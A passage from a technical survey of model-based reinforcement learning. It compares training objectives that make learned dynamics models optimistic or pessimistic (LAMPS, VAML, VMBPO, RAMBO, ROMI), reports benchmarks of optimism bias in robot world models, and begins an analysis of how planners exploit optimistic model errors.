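The best model gives $c$ a success probability of 1 and $a$ a success probability of 0. The agent then switches to $c$, which reverses the signs, so the best model now gives $a$ a 1 and $c$ a 0. This can go on forever. Changing the model stops improving the objective only if the agent picks $a$ and $c$ half the time each, as the data policy did. Without an anchor, the objective therefore amounts to imitating the data policy, and $a$'s higher success rate makes no difference.

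Adding $\lambda$ times the average log-likelihood of the data makes the objective depend on the recorded outcomes again. Suppose the success rates in the data match the true ones. With $\lambda = 100$ and the agent choosing $a$, the best model assigns success probabilities of 0.475 to $a$ and 0.217 to $c$. The predicted returns of 4.75 and 2.17 are in the right order, so the agent stays with $a$. With $\lambda = 1$, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.92, and the agent switches to $c$.

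With $\lambda = 100$, the model is slightly pessimistic about $a$ even though $a$ is in the data, because the agent picks it more often than the data policy did. Action $b$ never occurs in the data, so the likelihood does not constrain it. If the model overrates $b$ at first and the agent picks it, the objective pushes the model's estimate of $b$'s chance of success down to 0. This protects the agent from bad unfamiliar actions, but here $b$ is the best action.

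### LAMPS and its moment-matching variant

Vemula and colleagues introduced LAMPS (Lazy Model-based Policy Search) in 2023 together with the identity. LAMPS changes the policy step but fits its model by ordinary maximum likelihood on all the data collected so far, although the survey attributes the signed objective to it.

A conventional planner looks for the best policy in the model, which in the worst case takes a number of simulated steps that grows exponentially with the task's horizon. LAMPS draws states from the exploration distribution $\nu$ and looks for a policy that no single change of action would improve by much at those states. Translated from costs into rewards, the condition is

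$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}\Big[\max_a \hat Q(s,a)-\hat V(s)\Big]\le\epsilon.$$

This controls the preference term of the identity, and the computation grows only polynomially with the horizon, but LAMPS relies more heavily on the exploration distribution than full planning does. Its guarantee multiplies $\epsilon$ by the coverage coefficient, while the guarantee for full planning does not multiply the planner's error by that coefficient.

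The variant LAMPS-MM, for "moment matching", keeps this policy step and replaces the likelihood with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big|\hat V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s''\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\hat V(s'')\big]\Big|.$$

Here $\hat V$ comes from the previous round's model and policy. Minimising the loss brings predicted and observed values closer together, so LAMPS-MM isn't designed to make the model optimistic on the data or pessimistic elsewhere either.

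The loss has an unintended bias when outcomes are random. It takes the absolute difference for each recorded outcome separately, so the best prediction is the median outcome instead of the mean. On the polished strip, four crossings in five lead to a value of 0.81 and the rest to 0.35. The exact model has an average loss of 0.15, but a model in which the robot never slides has an average loss of 0.09, so LAMPS-MM would choose the optimistic model. Vemula and colleagues state that the error goes to zero if the candidate models include the true dynamics, but this holds only if chance does not affect the value of the next state. Squaring the difference would remove the bias, because the mean minimises squared error.

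Vemula and colleagues tested LAMPS-MM on two small problems. One was a decision tree three steps deep, much like their example in which only the action at state A matters. Maximum likelihood settled on the model that is wrong only at the critical state, while LAMPS-MM came to favour the one that is right there. The other was a linear system whose dynamics changed over time, while the candidate models had fixed dynamics. Apart from a penalty on control effort, the objective depended only on the final state. LAMPS-MM quickly found a simple model that brought the system to the right final state, while maximum likelihood was slow because it was fitting every step.

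LAMPS itself did well on larger tasks:

- On a simulated helicopter that had to follow a set path, it learned a better policy than full planning from the same amount of data and with far less computation.
- On locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, it needed fewer real steps than a version of MBPO with the same exploration data. It matched or beat a version that did twice as much computation. The lead was largest on the humanoid, the hardest task.
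- In a maze with sparse rewards, it beat the same MBPO baseline by a wide margin.

These results do not provide evidence for the signed objective. In the MuJoCo comparison, LAMPS and the baseline with exploration data fitted their models the same way, so the lead came from the policy step. Vemula and colleagues explain the maze result by the fact that LAMPS optimises its policy only at exploration states and so does not exploit errors elsewhere in the model. The survey contributes the interpretation of the identity as a training objective, but it reports no experiment that tests the objective in that form.

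### Losses that aim at zero signed error

Training a model on values instead of states is older than LAMPS. Farahmand and colleagues proposed value-aware model learning (VAML) in 2017. In the survey's notation it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\;\max_V\Big|V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s''\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s'')]\Big|^2.$$

The true value function is unknown, so VAML minimizes the model's error for whichever value function in a set makes that error largest. A 2018 version uses the agent's latest estimate instead. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero (2020) similarly trains its model to predict values, along with rewards. Grimm and colleagues (2020) instead require the model to be correct for a set of policies and value functions. As the set grows, fewer models meet this requirement, until only the true dynamics are left.

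All of these losses push the signed error toward zero on the data and do not control its sign elsewhere. Wei and colleagues write that value-equivalent models become optimistic on some state-action pairs and pessimistic on others. That may describe the errors that remain after training, but a loss that treats both signs alike is not designed to produce this pattern. Wei and colleagues also note that value-prediction methods do not make a model optimistic or pessimistic by default.

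Voloshin and colleagues (2021) tried to make the loss relevant to the learned policy by minimising

$$\max_{w,V}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[w(s,a)\Big(V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s''\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s'')]\Big)\Big]\Big|.$$

The weights $w$ stand for the unknown ratio between the learned policy's occupancy and the data policy's. This loss averages the differences before taking the absolute value, so it avoids the bias towards the median. But no weighting helps with state-action pairs that never occur in the data.

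Another weakness of value-aware losses is that the value estimate can be wrong. A model can reduce the loss by predicting a strange state to which the value network happens to assign the right value. Voelcker and colleagues (2022) therefore went back to comparing states, but weighted the error in each dimension by how strongly that dimension affects the value. Their method performed about as well as maximum likelihood with large networks, and better with smaller networks or when they added distracting state variables.

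### A signed objective from demonstrations

An algorithm that does use the signed terms comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers the reward function from an expert's behaviour. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert acts on an internal model of the dynamics, which may be wrong. Their method estimates the reward function and this internal model together, by maximising

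$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\log\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

The first term is high if the learned policy is likely to take the expert's actions. The second term is the same likelihood anchor as before, but here it comes from a prior belief about the expert, and a large $\lambda$ represents confidence that the expert's internal model is accurate.

An expert's action becomes more likely if its $\hat Q$ rises relative to the alternatives. A higher reward or a predicted next state with a higher value can raise it. Following the gradient therefore raises the predicted values after the expert's actions and lowers them after the learned policy's actions, as the survey's objective does.

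The learned policy in this method also earns a bonus for randomness, which gives it the form $\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\hat Q(s,a)-\hat V(s)$. Substituting this and adding up the discounted terms along the expert's real path gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[R]-\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s_0)]+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[\delta_{\hat V}],$$

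where $d^E$ is the expert's real occupancy. The last term is the signed error on the expert's data, so optimism there raises the likelihood. If $\lambda$ is large, the model has to be accurate on those data and the last term is close to zero. The model can then raise the likelihood only by lowering $\hat V(s_0)$, the predicted value at the start. The recorded transitions are fixed, so it has to do this through transitions that the data do not constrain. A belief that the expert understands the environment well thus leads to worst-case dynamics outside the data, without the explicit uncertainty penalties that other offline methods use.

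In a small experiment on a 5-by-5 grid, an expert walked from the lower left corner to the upper right, and diagonal moves were illegal. With a weak anchor ($\lambda = 0.001$), the estimated model included many diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal. A model fitted beforehand by maximum likelihood also included illegal moves, but in random directions. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 and then 10 reduced the number of illegal moves in the estimated model. The weak anchor also distorted the estimated reward. The true reward marks only the goal corner as a target, with a weight of 1, but the estimated weight was 0.21 with $\lambda = 0.001$ and 0.43 with $\lambda = 0.5$. If the model makes the goal too easy to reach, a less precise reward is enough to explain the expert's route.

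Wei and colleagues then tested two versions of the method on half-cheetah, hopper and walker, each with three datasets from D4RL, a standard offline learning collection. BM-IRL keeps both signed terms in the model's objective, while RM-IRL drops the one that raises values after the expert's actions. BM-IRL scored higher in seven of the nine settings, which is some evidence that the optimistic term helps, although the two versions also update the reward differently. BM-IRL's performance also fluctuated more during training. The two versions beat the other algorithms in six settings. They fell clearly behind on half-cheetah with data that covered little of the expert's behaviour, possibly because the worst-case model was too conservative there.

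### Optimistic models with a corrected reward

Chow and colleagues arrived at an optimistic model from another direction in 2020, with Variational Model-Based Policy Optimization (VMBPO). They used a framework called control as inference, in which one assumes that the agent has succeeded and works out which actions and transitions would then be likely. Successful runs include more than their share of lucky transitions, so the inferred dynamics are luckier than the real ones. According to the survey, the best model is

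$$\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\;\propto\;M(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}.$$

On the polished strip, with values of 0.81 and 0.35, this raises the crossing probability from 0.80 to 0.86. If all rewards were ten times as large, the probability would be 0.998, so how optimistic the model is depends on the scale of the reward. Because the model only reweights the real transition probabilities, transitions that never happen in reality keep probability zero, and deterministic transitions don't change.

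VMBPO also corrects the reward by adding $\log(M/\hat M)$, which is negative for transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality. On the strip, the crossing's value under the optimistic model is 0.75 without the correction and 0.73 with it, still above the true value of 0.72. In general the corrected value is $\log\mathbb{E}_M[e^{V}]$, which is never below the true average $\mathbb{E}_M[V]$.

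*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) showed that VMBPO therefore maximises an upper bound on the expected return, and that this bound favours policies with variable returns. In a three-state example, one state gave slightly more reward than another, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. VMBPO chose the windy state and received less reward.

Their own method works with the logarithm of the return. For a single gamble with a positive payoff $R$,

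$$\log\mathbb{E}_M[R]=\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat M}\Big[\frac{M}{\hat M}R\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat M}\Big[\log R+\log\frac{M}{\hat M}\Big].$$

The first step rewrites the real average as a weighted average over the model's outcomes. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side becomes the objective for both the model and the policy. Whatever the model predicts, the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the real return. With several steps, the corrected reward becomes

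$$\tilde r=(1-\gamma)\log r+\log\frac{M}{\hat M}-(1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma),$$

and its discounted sum is still a lower bound for every model and policy, as long as all rewards are positive.

The best model is again optimistic. It weights each real trajectory by its return, which gives a crossing probability of 0.90 on the strip. The predicted value would be 0.77 without the correction. In this simple case, the correction makes the bound equal to the logarithm of the true value of 0.72. Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) also chose a return-weighted model, because sampling from it gives the lowest-variance estimate of the real return.

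Since the agent does not know $M$, Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish recorded next states from predicted ones. If $C$ is its estimated probability that a transition is real, $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$ estimates the correction. At recorded state-action pairs, the model maximises

$$\hat V(s')+\log\frac{C(s,a,s')}{1-C(s,a,s')}.$$

The value term makes the model optimistic, and the classifier term keeps its predictions realistic. The lower bound is guaranteed only if the classifier is perfect. Away from the data, there are no recorded next states to compare with the model's predictions, so whether the model is optimistic or pessimistic there depends on how the networks generalise.

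In a 10-by-10 grid with random noise, the method solved the task sooner than Q-learning did with the correct dynamics. In the learned model, the noise tended to push the agent towards the goal. A second grid had obstacles too small for the model to represent. The reward correction made the policy avoid the area around them, while a version without the correction tried to go through a wall.

On larger tasks, however, the correction discouraged exploration and hurt performance, so Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's reward. The policy then maximised ordinary reward in an optimistic model, without the lower bound. This version did about as well as MBPO on three locomotion tasks and better on all four tasks of a robot manipulation benchmark. On one manipulation task, it also beat two other decision-aware losses, including VAML. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the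 model wrongly predicted that the puck would move towards the arm before the arm touched it. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this mistake could make the task easier to explore.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from optimism. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the manipulation results to a more accurate model of contact between objects. Results for VMBPO are also mixed. According to the survey, Chow and colleagues found that it beat MBPO on six MuJoCo tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues found that their simplified method beat VMBPO's published results on three tasks but did only about as well as MBPO. Not all methods of this type overestimate value. Ghugare and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to compressed representations of the state and found that the value estimates were consistently too low.

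### Adversarial models for offline learning

Offline, an agent cannot discover an optimistic mistake by trying it out, which is a reason to use only the pessimistic half of the signed objective. Uehara and Sun (2021) set this up as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the model:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\hat M\in\mathcal M_\xi}J_{\hat M}(\pi).$$

The set $\mathcal M_\xi$ contains the models whose average distance from the maximum-likelihood model on the data is at most $\xi$. If the maximum-likelihood model is accurate enough on the data, the resulting policy is competitive with any policy that the data cover. Because the constraint limits only the average, a model in the set can still differ greatly from the maximum-likelihood model on a small part of the data. For example, if the strip makes up 1% of the data and $\xi$ is 0.005, the adversary can shift 0.5 of the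 probability mass in the strip and lower the chance of crossing from 0.8 to 0.3.

RAMBO (Robust Adversarial Model-Based Offline reinforcement learning), which Rigter and colleagues introduced in 2022, turned the game into a practical algorithm. Its model minimises

$$\lambda\,J_{\hat M}(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

Here $\lambda$ multiplies the adversarial term instead of the likelihood, so a small $\lambda$ keeps the model close to the data. The objective is meant to make the model accurate on the data and pessimistic where the policy's simulated path leaves them. It does not lower predictions where the policy does not go. According to the survey, RAMBO had the best overall results on the MuJoCo tasks in its comparison, and clearly beat other model-based methods on a harder set of maze tasks.

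More recent tests raise doubts about how much the adversarial term contributed. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, point out that RAMBO's published setting for $\lambda$ was as low as 0.0003. They varied it on nine D4RL datasets and show what happened on a half-cheetah dataset that includes expert data:

| $\lambda$ | Estimated action values |
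|---|---|
| 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 | no clear difference |
| 0.05 | diverged to very negative values |
| 0.1 | diverged, with exploding gradients and a collapse of training |

On that dataset, the published $\lambda$ gave about the same value estimates as no adversary, and a $\lambda$ large enough to change the estimates caused training to fail. Qiao and colleagues give two reasons. RAMBO keeps $\lambda$ fixed, although in the underlying theory it should adjust during training until the constraint holds. The gradient also moves the model towards regions where the value falls steeply, and this effect can reinforce itself. The training objective therefore has the right signs in theory, but its strength is very hard to control.

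### Pessimism on the data

The alternative that Qiao and colleagues propose, ROMI, limits how far the adversary can move the next state. For each recorded next state $s'$, the agent samples nearby states $\tilde s'_i$ within a radius $\xi$ and finds the one with the lowest estimated value. The loss for the model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\hat V(\hat s')\big]-\min_i\hat V(\tilde s'_i)\Big)^2,$$

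where $\hat V$ is the current value estimate.

Suppose a recorded move takes the robot to a spot two steps from the dock, worth 0.81, and the radius includes a spot three steps from the dock, worth 0.73. The model then learns to predict a value of 0.73. This error of −0.08 occurs on the data, where the model should be optimistic under the survey's recipe. A larger radius makes the model more pessimistic, so the user can control pessimism more directly than with RAMBO's $\lambda$.

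Qiao and colleagues derive the radius from a limit on the average distance the adversary may move probability. The adversary could therefore move half the probability twice that far and leave the rest in place, but ROMI searches only within the radius. If the value drops sharply just outside it, the search misses the drop, and the loss is milder than the worst case it is meant to represent.

Outside the data, ROMI relies on the model to generalise its pessimism. The paper shows that the learned action values can exceed the true ones by at most $\gamma\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon_1$ is the model's largest generalisation error on simulated transitions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an $\epsilon_1$ of 0.1 still allows an overestimate of 0.9. To keep $\epsilon_1$ small, ROMI fits the model by weighted maximum likelihood and adjusts the weights of the recorded transitions so that the fitted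 model has a low value loss. Compared with training on the value loss directly, this keeps the predicted states realistic as well as their values. Qiao and colleagues report that ROMI significantly outperforms RAMBO on D4RL and on NeoRL, another offline benchmark. It matches or beats other leading methods on datasets where RAMBO usually does poorly.

The methods differ in the signs that their training objectives favour:

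| Method | Error on the data | Error away from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Survey's signed objective, with an anchor | Optimistic where the data policy goes more often than the learned policy | Pessimistic where the learned policy goes |
| LAMPS | No intended sign | No intended sign |
| LAMPS-MM and value-aware losses | Aims at zero | No intended sign |
| BM-IRL | Optimistic after the expert's actions, less so as $\lambda$ grows | Pessimistic where the learned policy goes |
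| RM-IRL and RAMBO | Close to zero | Pessimistic where the learned policy goes |
| VMBPO and *Mismatched No More* | Optimistic, with a correction to the reward | No direct control |
| ROMI | Pessimistic | Depends on generalisation |

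## Which way ordinary models err outside their data

Ordinary maximum-likelihood training has no term that favours optimistic or pessimistic errors. Whether the model overrates or underrates an action that never occurs in the data depends on

- the network's architecture, regularisation and random starting weights;
- the mix of successes and failures in the data;
- the reward model, if the agent learns one, since it can misjudge even a correctly predicted state;
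- the value function that scores the predicted next state.

Many different predictors can fit data from a single policy. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers data that contain only one action, $\pi(x)$, for each situation $x$. For any predictor of success $f(x,a)$, the predictor $h(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$ ignores the action and fits the data equally well.

If the robot always took the detour from a certain point in the room and always reached the dock, a model that predicts success there for every action fits the data perfectly but is optimistic about driving into the wall. If the robot always drove into the wall from that point instead, a model that predicts failure for every action fits perfectly but is pessimistic about the detour. The proof establishes only that such fits are possible, and a real network may still learn from similar situations that the action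 matters.

A predictor that ignores the action fits the data poorly once they contain a success and a failure from the same situation. Its combined log loss on the two outcomes is at least $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$, which it reaches by giving each a probability of one half. A predictor whose log-odds of success differ by 4 between the two actions can reduce this loss to 0.25.

### Reversion to a constant prediction

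Many researchers expected neural networks to make erratic and overconfident predictions far from their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions often moved towards a constant. This constant was close to the best prediction that a network could make without seeing the input at all:

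$$f^*=\arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(f,y_i).$$

$f^*$ is the average of the training labels $y_i$ under squared error, and the frequency of each class under the usual classification loss.

Kang and colleagues trained image and text networks on eight datasets with three loss functions and tested them on shifted data, such as noisy images or sketches in place of photographs. The more easily a separate classifier could tell the test data from the training data, the closer the networks' predictions came to the constant. There were exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

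This happens because the weights in the later layers respond mainly to a few directions typical of training inputs. Features of unfamiliar inputs only partly align with these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to $f^*$. They proved parts of this explanation, but only for simplified networks.

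The sign of the error follows from the constant. If a reward model trained on squared error reverts completely, it predicts the average recorded reward $\bar r_a$ for action $a$, and its error is

$$\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)=\bar r_a-R(s,a).$$

The model is optimistic wherever the real reward is below the recorded average and pessimistic wherever it is above. If success gives 1 and failure gives 0, the errors are:

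| Successes in the data | Error if the unfamiliar action fails | Error if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.05 | −0.95 |
| 90% | +0.90 | −0.10 |

A model trained on data with mostly low rewards is very pessimistic about good unfamiliar actions, and one trained on mostly successes is very optimistic about bad ones. A model's average error on unfamiliar actions is the success rate in the data minus the success rate among those actions, so a positive error is optimistic. A model trained on expert demonstrations is likely to be optimistic, because experts avoid the actions that fail.

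An optimistic error of this kind does not necessarily make the agent choose an unfamiliar action. If the recorded averages are similar for all actions, the agent would prefer the unfamiliar action only where its familiar options have below-average rewards.

Kang and colleagues demonstrate the cautious case with an agent that labels images from ten classes. A correct label earns 1, a wrong label earns −4 and abstaining earns 0. The average reward in the training data is −3.5 for each class. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predicted rewards reverted toward that average, so the agent abstained more often. If the training data had contained only correct labels, the average would have been +1, and the same reversion would have led the agent to keep labeling images.

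These experiments did not include dynamics models. If a dynamics model reverts in the same way, it predicts the average recorded next state. Suppose that state is five steps from the dock and has a value of 0.59, while an unfamiliar move would really leave the robot twenty steps from the dock, where the value is 0.12. The error is then +0.47. If the two distances were swapped, it would be −0.47. Many networks instead predict the change in state. If the robot drove towards the dock in most recorded runs, the average change is a step towards the dock, and the model may predict that the robot moves smoothly across a carpet that would really stop its wheels. For models of images or latent states, the average may not correspond to any real state, and the sign of the error then depends on the value that the value network assigns to that average.

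### An early test with low-reward data

An experiment from 2020 came close to testing the low-reward case. Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020), in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, compared five designs of image-based model using the same planner. In an appendix, they trained the models on low-reward states of the cheetah-run task and evaluated their reward predictions on trajectories that included high-reward states. The table sets their description of four designs beside results from a separate experiment, in which all models trained on a broad fixed dataset:

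| Design | Predictions for unseen high rewards | Score in the separate experiment (maximum 1,000) | Median reward error there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts images, reads rewards from them | Pessimistic | 503 | 0.04 |
| Predicts latent states, reads rewards from them | Pessimistic | 502 | 0.08 |
| Predicts latent states, reads rewards from decoded images | Too optimistic | 282 | 0.20 |
| Predicts rewards only | Large errors | 217 | 0.23 |

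The two best-performing designs were pessimistic, as expected if their predictions reverted to a low average. But a third design trained on the same data became optimistic, so the data mix alone does not determine whether a model errs optimistically or pessimistically.

Babaeizadeh and colleagues suggest that excessive optimism explains the third design's low score. That design was also much less accurate on the broad dataset, which could explain the score just as well. The experiment covered a single task, and its models are several generations old, so it is mainly of historical interest.

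### Robot world models that predict success

Robot datasets usually have the opposite mix, because their creators collect successful demonstrations and often filter out failures. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests how world models handle actions that should fail. It alters each successful manipulation sequence in one of six ways, such as weakening the grip, releasing the object too early or tilting the wrist. The model then predicts a video of the result. For models that take text instead of motor commands, the instructions describe the failure.

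The benchmark reports how often each model preserves the failure. Subtracting that from 100% gives the rate of optimism bias:

| Model | Input | Optimism bias |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 14B | Motor commands | 87.2% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Motor commands | 87.2% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Motor commands | 84.6% |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Motor commands | 82.5% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Motor commands | 76.9% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 69.2% |
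| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 64.1% |
| WanX | Text | 53.8% |
| DreamDojo 2B | Motor commands | 51.3% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 43.6% |
| WAN 2.2 5B | Text | 43.6% |
| WAN 2.1 14B | Text | 12.8% |

All but one of these rates match a whole number of cases out of 39, and the other matches a whole number out of 40, so each was probably calculated from about 40 videos. With so few videos, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The order of the models in the middle of the table is therefore uncertain, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

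Yang and colleagues attribute the bias to training data that consists mostly of successes. A model trained on such data learns what usually happens in a scene and gives little weight to the action. Their results for DreamDojo 2B fit this explanation. Further training on data from the GR-1 humanoid robot raised its completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but also its optimism bias from 51% to 77%. The larger DreamDojo model improved similarly on ordinary tasks, while its bias stayed at 87%.

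The rates may not measure predicted success alone. DreamDojo 14B completed only 18% of ordinary tasks in a separate test, so it would be strange if it showed real success for 87% of failing actions. The bias test also compares the video for the altered action with the video for the original one, so a model that ignores the alteration could count as optimistic even if neither video shows a finished task. Yang and colleagues warn that WAN 2.1's low bias may just mean that it rarely produces a recognisable success. In a pilot study, human annotators found only 7% of its videos physically plausible.

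The pilot study also reports Happy Horse's bias inconsistently, as 62.1% in the text and 35.7% in the table. An arrow in the table marks higher values as better, so the column may show the percentage of failures preserved. The bias would then be 64.3%, which is close to the figure in the text but doesn't match it. For the main results, vision-language models judged the videos, and they agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time on a held-out sample.

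### Less optimism without better discrimination

Xu and colleagues executed the altered actions to check their real outcomes. They tested Cosmos Policy, a robot model that also predicts the value of an action, on 484 action sequences that had failed in the LIBERO-Goal simulation tasks. The released model gave 79% of them a value above 0.5. Its average value was nearly the same for failing actions (0.601) as for matching successful ones (0.603).

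Their repair method, CureWM, starts from a successful demonstration and changes the actions from some point onwards, with varying severity. Each altered sequence runs in simulation or on a real robot, and its actual outcome becomes the label. For LIBERO, this produced 242 failures and 580 successes, which they added to the original data before continuing training with the original objective. The model thus saw different actions from the same starting situation, which data from a single policy lack.

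The table shows results for the released model and the main repaired model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Tasks | Failures rated above 0.5 | Successes rated 0.5 or below | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.1% → 30.2% | 30.5% → 38.0% | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| Spatial | 65.7% → 47.7% | 36.6% → 35.0% | 0.52 → 0.63 |
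| Object | 54.5% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.46 → 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.7% → 99.4% | 0.48 → 0.49 |

On the Goal tasks, the same amount of extra training on only the original data left optimism at about 80%, compared with 30% to 43% for four separately trained CureWM models. Only the Goal tasks contributed altered sequences to the training data, so the smaller improvements on Spatial and Object show some transfer.

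On LIBERO-10 the model was almost never optimistic about failures, but it also rated nearly all successes as failures. The 0.5 threshold may be partly responsible, because LIBERO-10 tasks are long and the training values shrink by 1% for every step that remains until success. Even a correct value is below 0.5 when 69 or more steps remain. But AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, stayed at chance level.

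Two further comparisons show how optimism can fall for the wrong reason:

- Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 new failures of the robot's own policy and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, with the same successes and training time. The policy failures lowered optimism from 79% to 67%, but the model reduced its values for successful actions almost as much as for failing ones. The difference between the two was only 0.014, compared with 0.124 for the altered demonstrations.
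- When they labelled every altered sequence a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded, optimism on the training failures fell to 10%, below CureWM's 17%. But the average value of successful actions fell to 0.147, and the model distinguished successes from failures less well than CureWM did.

The evidence for generalisation is limited. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations that were not in the original training data, and all 53 came from three demonstrations. On those failures, optimism fell from 26% in the released model to 11% after repair. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak-grip failures but did not improve for oscillating-contact failures.

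Xu and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, a video prediction model, on a real robot arm that had to pick up and place a cup. They counted a prediction as optimistic if it was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. A model trained further on successful demonstrations was optimistic in 27 of 30 failing cases, and CureWM in 10 of 30. This distance measure overstates optimism. For 15 failing actions, 6 of CureWM's predictions counted as successes by distance, but human raters judged none of them to be successes.

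Better predictions did not lead to better control. On LIBERO, the repaired model's average task success was 96.6%, slightly below the released model's 98.7%. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, an early version trained on altered grasps opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28.

### Offline, online and expert-only data

Data other than successful demonstrations can also lead to overestimates. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared agents on 31 simulated tasks using DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a latent world model. An Active agent collected its own data. A Passive agent trained offline on everything the Active agent had collected, including its early failures. A Tandem agent trained on the same batches as the Active agent, in the same order, and differed only in its random starting weights.

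Both offline agents usually scored lower than the Active agent, and their world models made larger errors on the states the agents visited. The data had been good enough for the Active agent's policy, but the offline policies reached other states and could not collect data there to correct the model. Model errors were only part of the cause. When a Tandem agent used the Active agent's world model throughout training, the difference in score nearly disappeared on some tasks but remained large on others.

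Chen and colleagues compared estimated values with actual returns in seven tasks. The offline agents' estimates were generally too high, and by a wider margin than the Active agent's. In one maze episode, the image decoded from the Passive agent's world-model state showed the ball near the goal, while the real ball was far away in an unfamiliar area.

Chen and colleagues found that Passive agents trained only on expert data did worse than those trained on the full dataset, and their world-model loss tended to grow during training. They treated the second half of the Active agent's data, collected after it had learned most of the task, as expert data. The smaller amount of data did not fully explain the drop, because a sample of the same size from the whole dataset generally gave better results. The exception was the maze, which the Active agent had solved early. Its later data there were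 repetitive, and the first half alone worked better than a mixture of both halves.

A model trained only on expert data would be optimistic if its predictions outside that data reverted to the data's average, because experts mostly succeed. These results are consistent with that, but low scores and high prediction losses do not show whether the errors are optimistic or pessimistic.

Passive agents recovered the Active agent's performance when they added about 10% new data from their own policy. An adaptive version collected data only when the world-model loss on its own episodes exceeded 1.35 times the loss on recorded ones, and it needed 5.7% new data on average. Data from an agent that only explored also helped, although a mixture of exploration and task reward worked better on hard tasks.

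### Measuring optimism

The usual measure of optimism is the predicted return minus the real return. Chen and colleagues took the value that the agent's value network assigned to the start of an episode and subtracted the discounted rewards that the agent then collected:

$$\hat V(s_0)-\sum_t \gamma^t r_t.$$

A single episode gives a noisy estimate of the real return. The value network also learns partly from its own predictions, so the difference between predicted value and observed return includes its errors as well as those of the world model. On one manipulation task, even the Active agent's error was larger than the true value. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing predicted rewards with actual rewards instead. Overestimation also does not always hurt performance, since the Passive agent did well on a four-legged running task despite overestimating its return.

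Even a perfect measurement would cover only the policy the agent carries out. The signed simulation lemma implies that the measurement averages the errors along that policy's real path and misses errors elsewhere. It is also more likely to pick up optimistic errors, because the agent chose the policy for its high predicted return.

In the earlier three-action example, Model 1 overrated the chosen action $a$ by 1 and underrated the best action $b$ by 5. Measuring the return of $a$ would make the model look slightly optimistic and would miss the pessimistic error that kept the agent from choosing $b$.

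Detecting pessimism requires outcomes for actions that the agent would not choose, either from existing data or from trying them. Some of those actions must succeed. A failed action already has the worst possible outcome, so the model cannot predict a worse one, and a benchmark of only failing actions can reveal only optimistic errors.

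## How policies exploit optimistic errors

An agent that chooses the policy with the highest predicted return favours policies whose returns its model overestimates, even if the model's errors average to zero across all policies.

### The best-looking of many plans

Suppose a planner compares $N$ plans, and the predicted return of plan $i$ is its real return plus an error, $\hat J_i = J_i + \epsilon_i$. Assume that each error has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$, which means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then for any $\lambda > 0$,

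$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i \epsilon_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max_i \epsilon_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda\epsilon_i}\big] \;\le\; N e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

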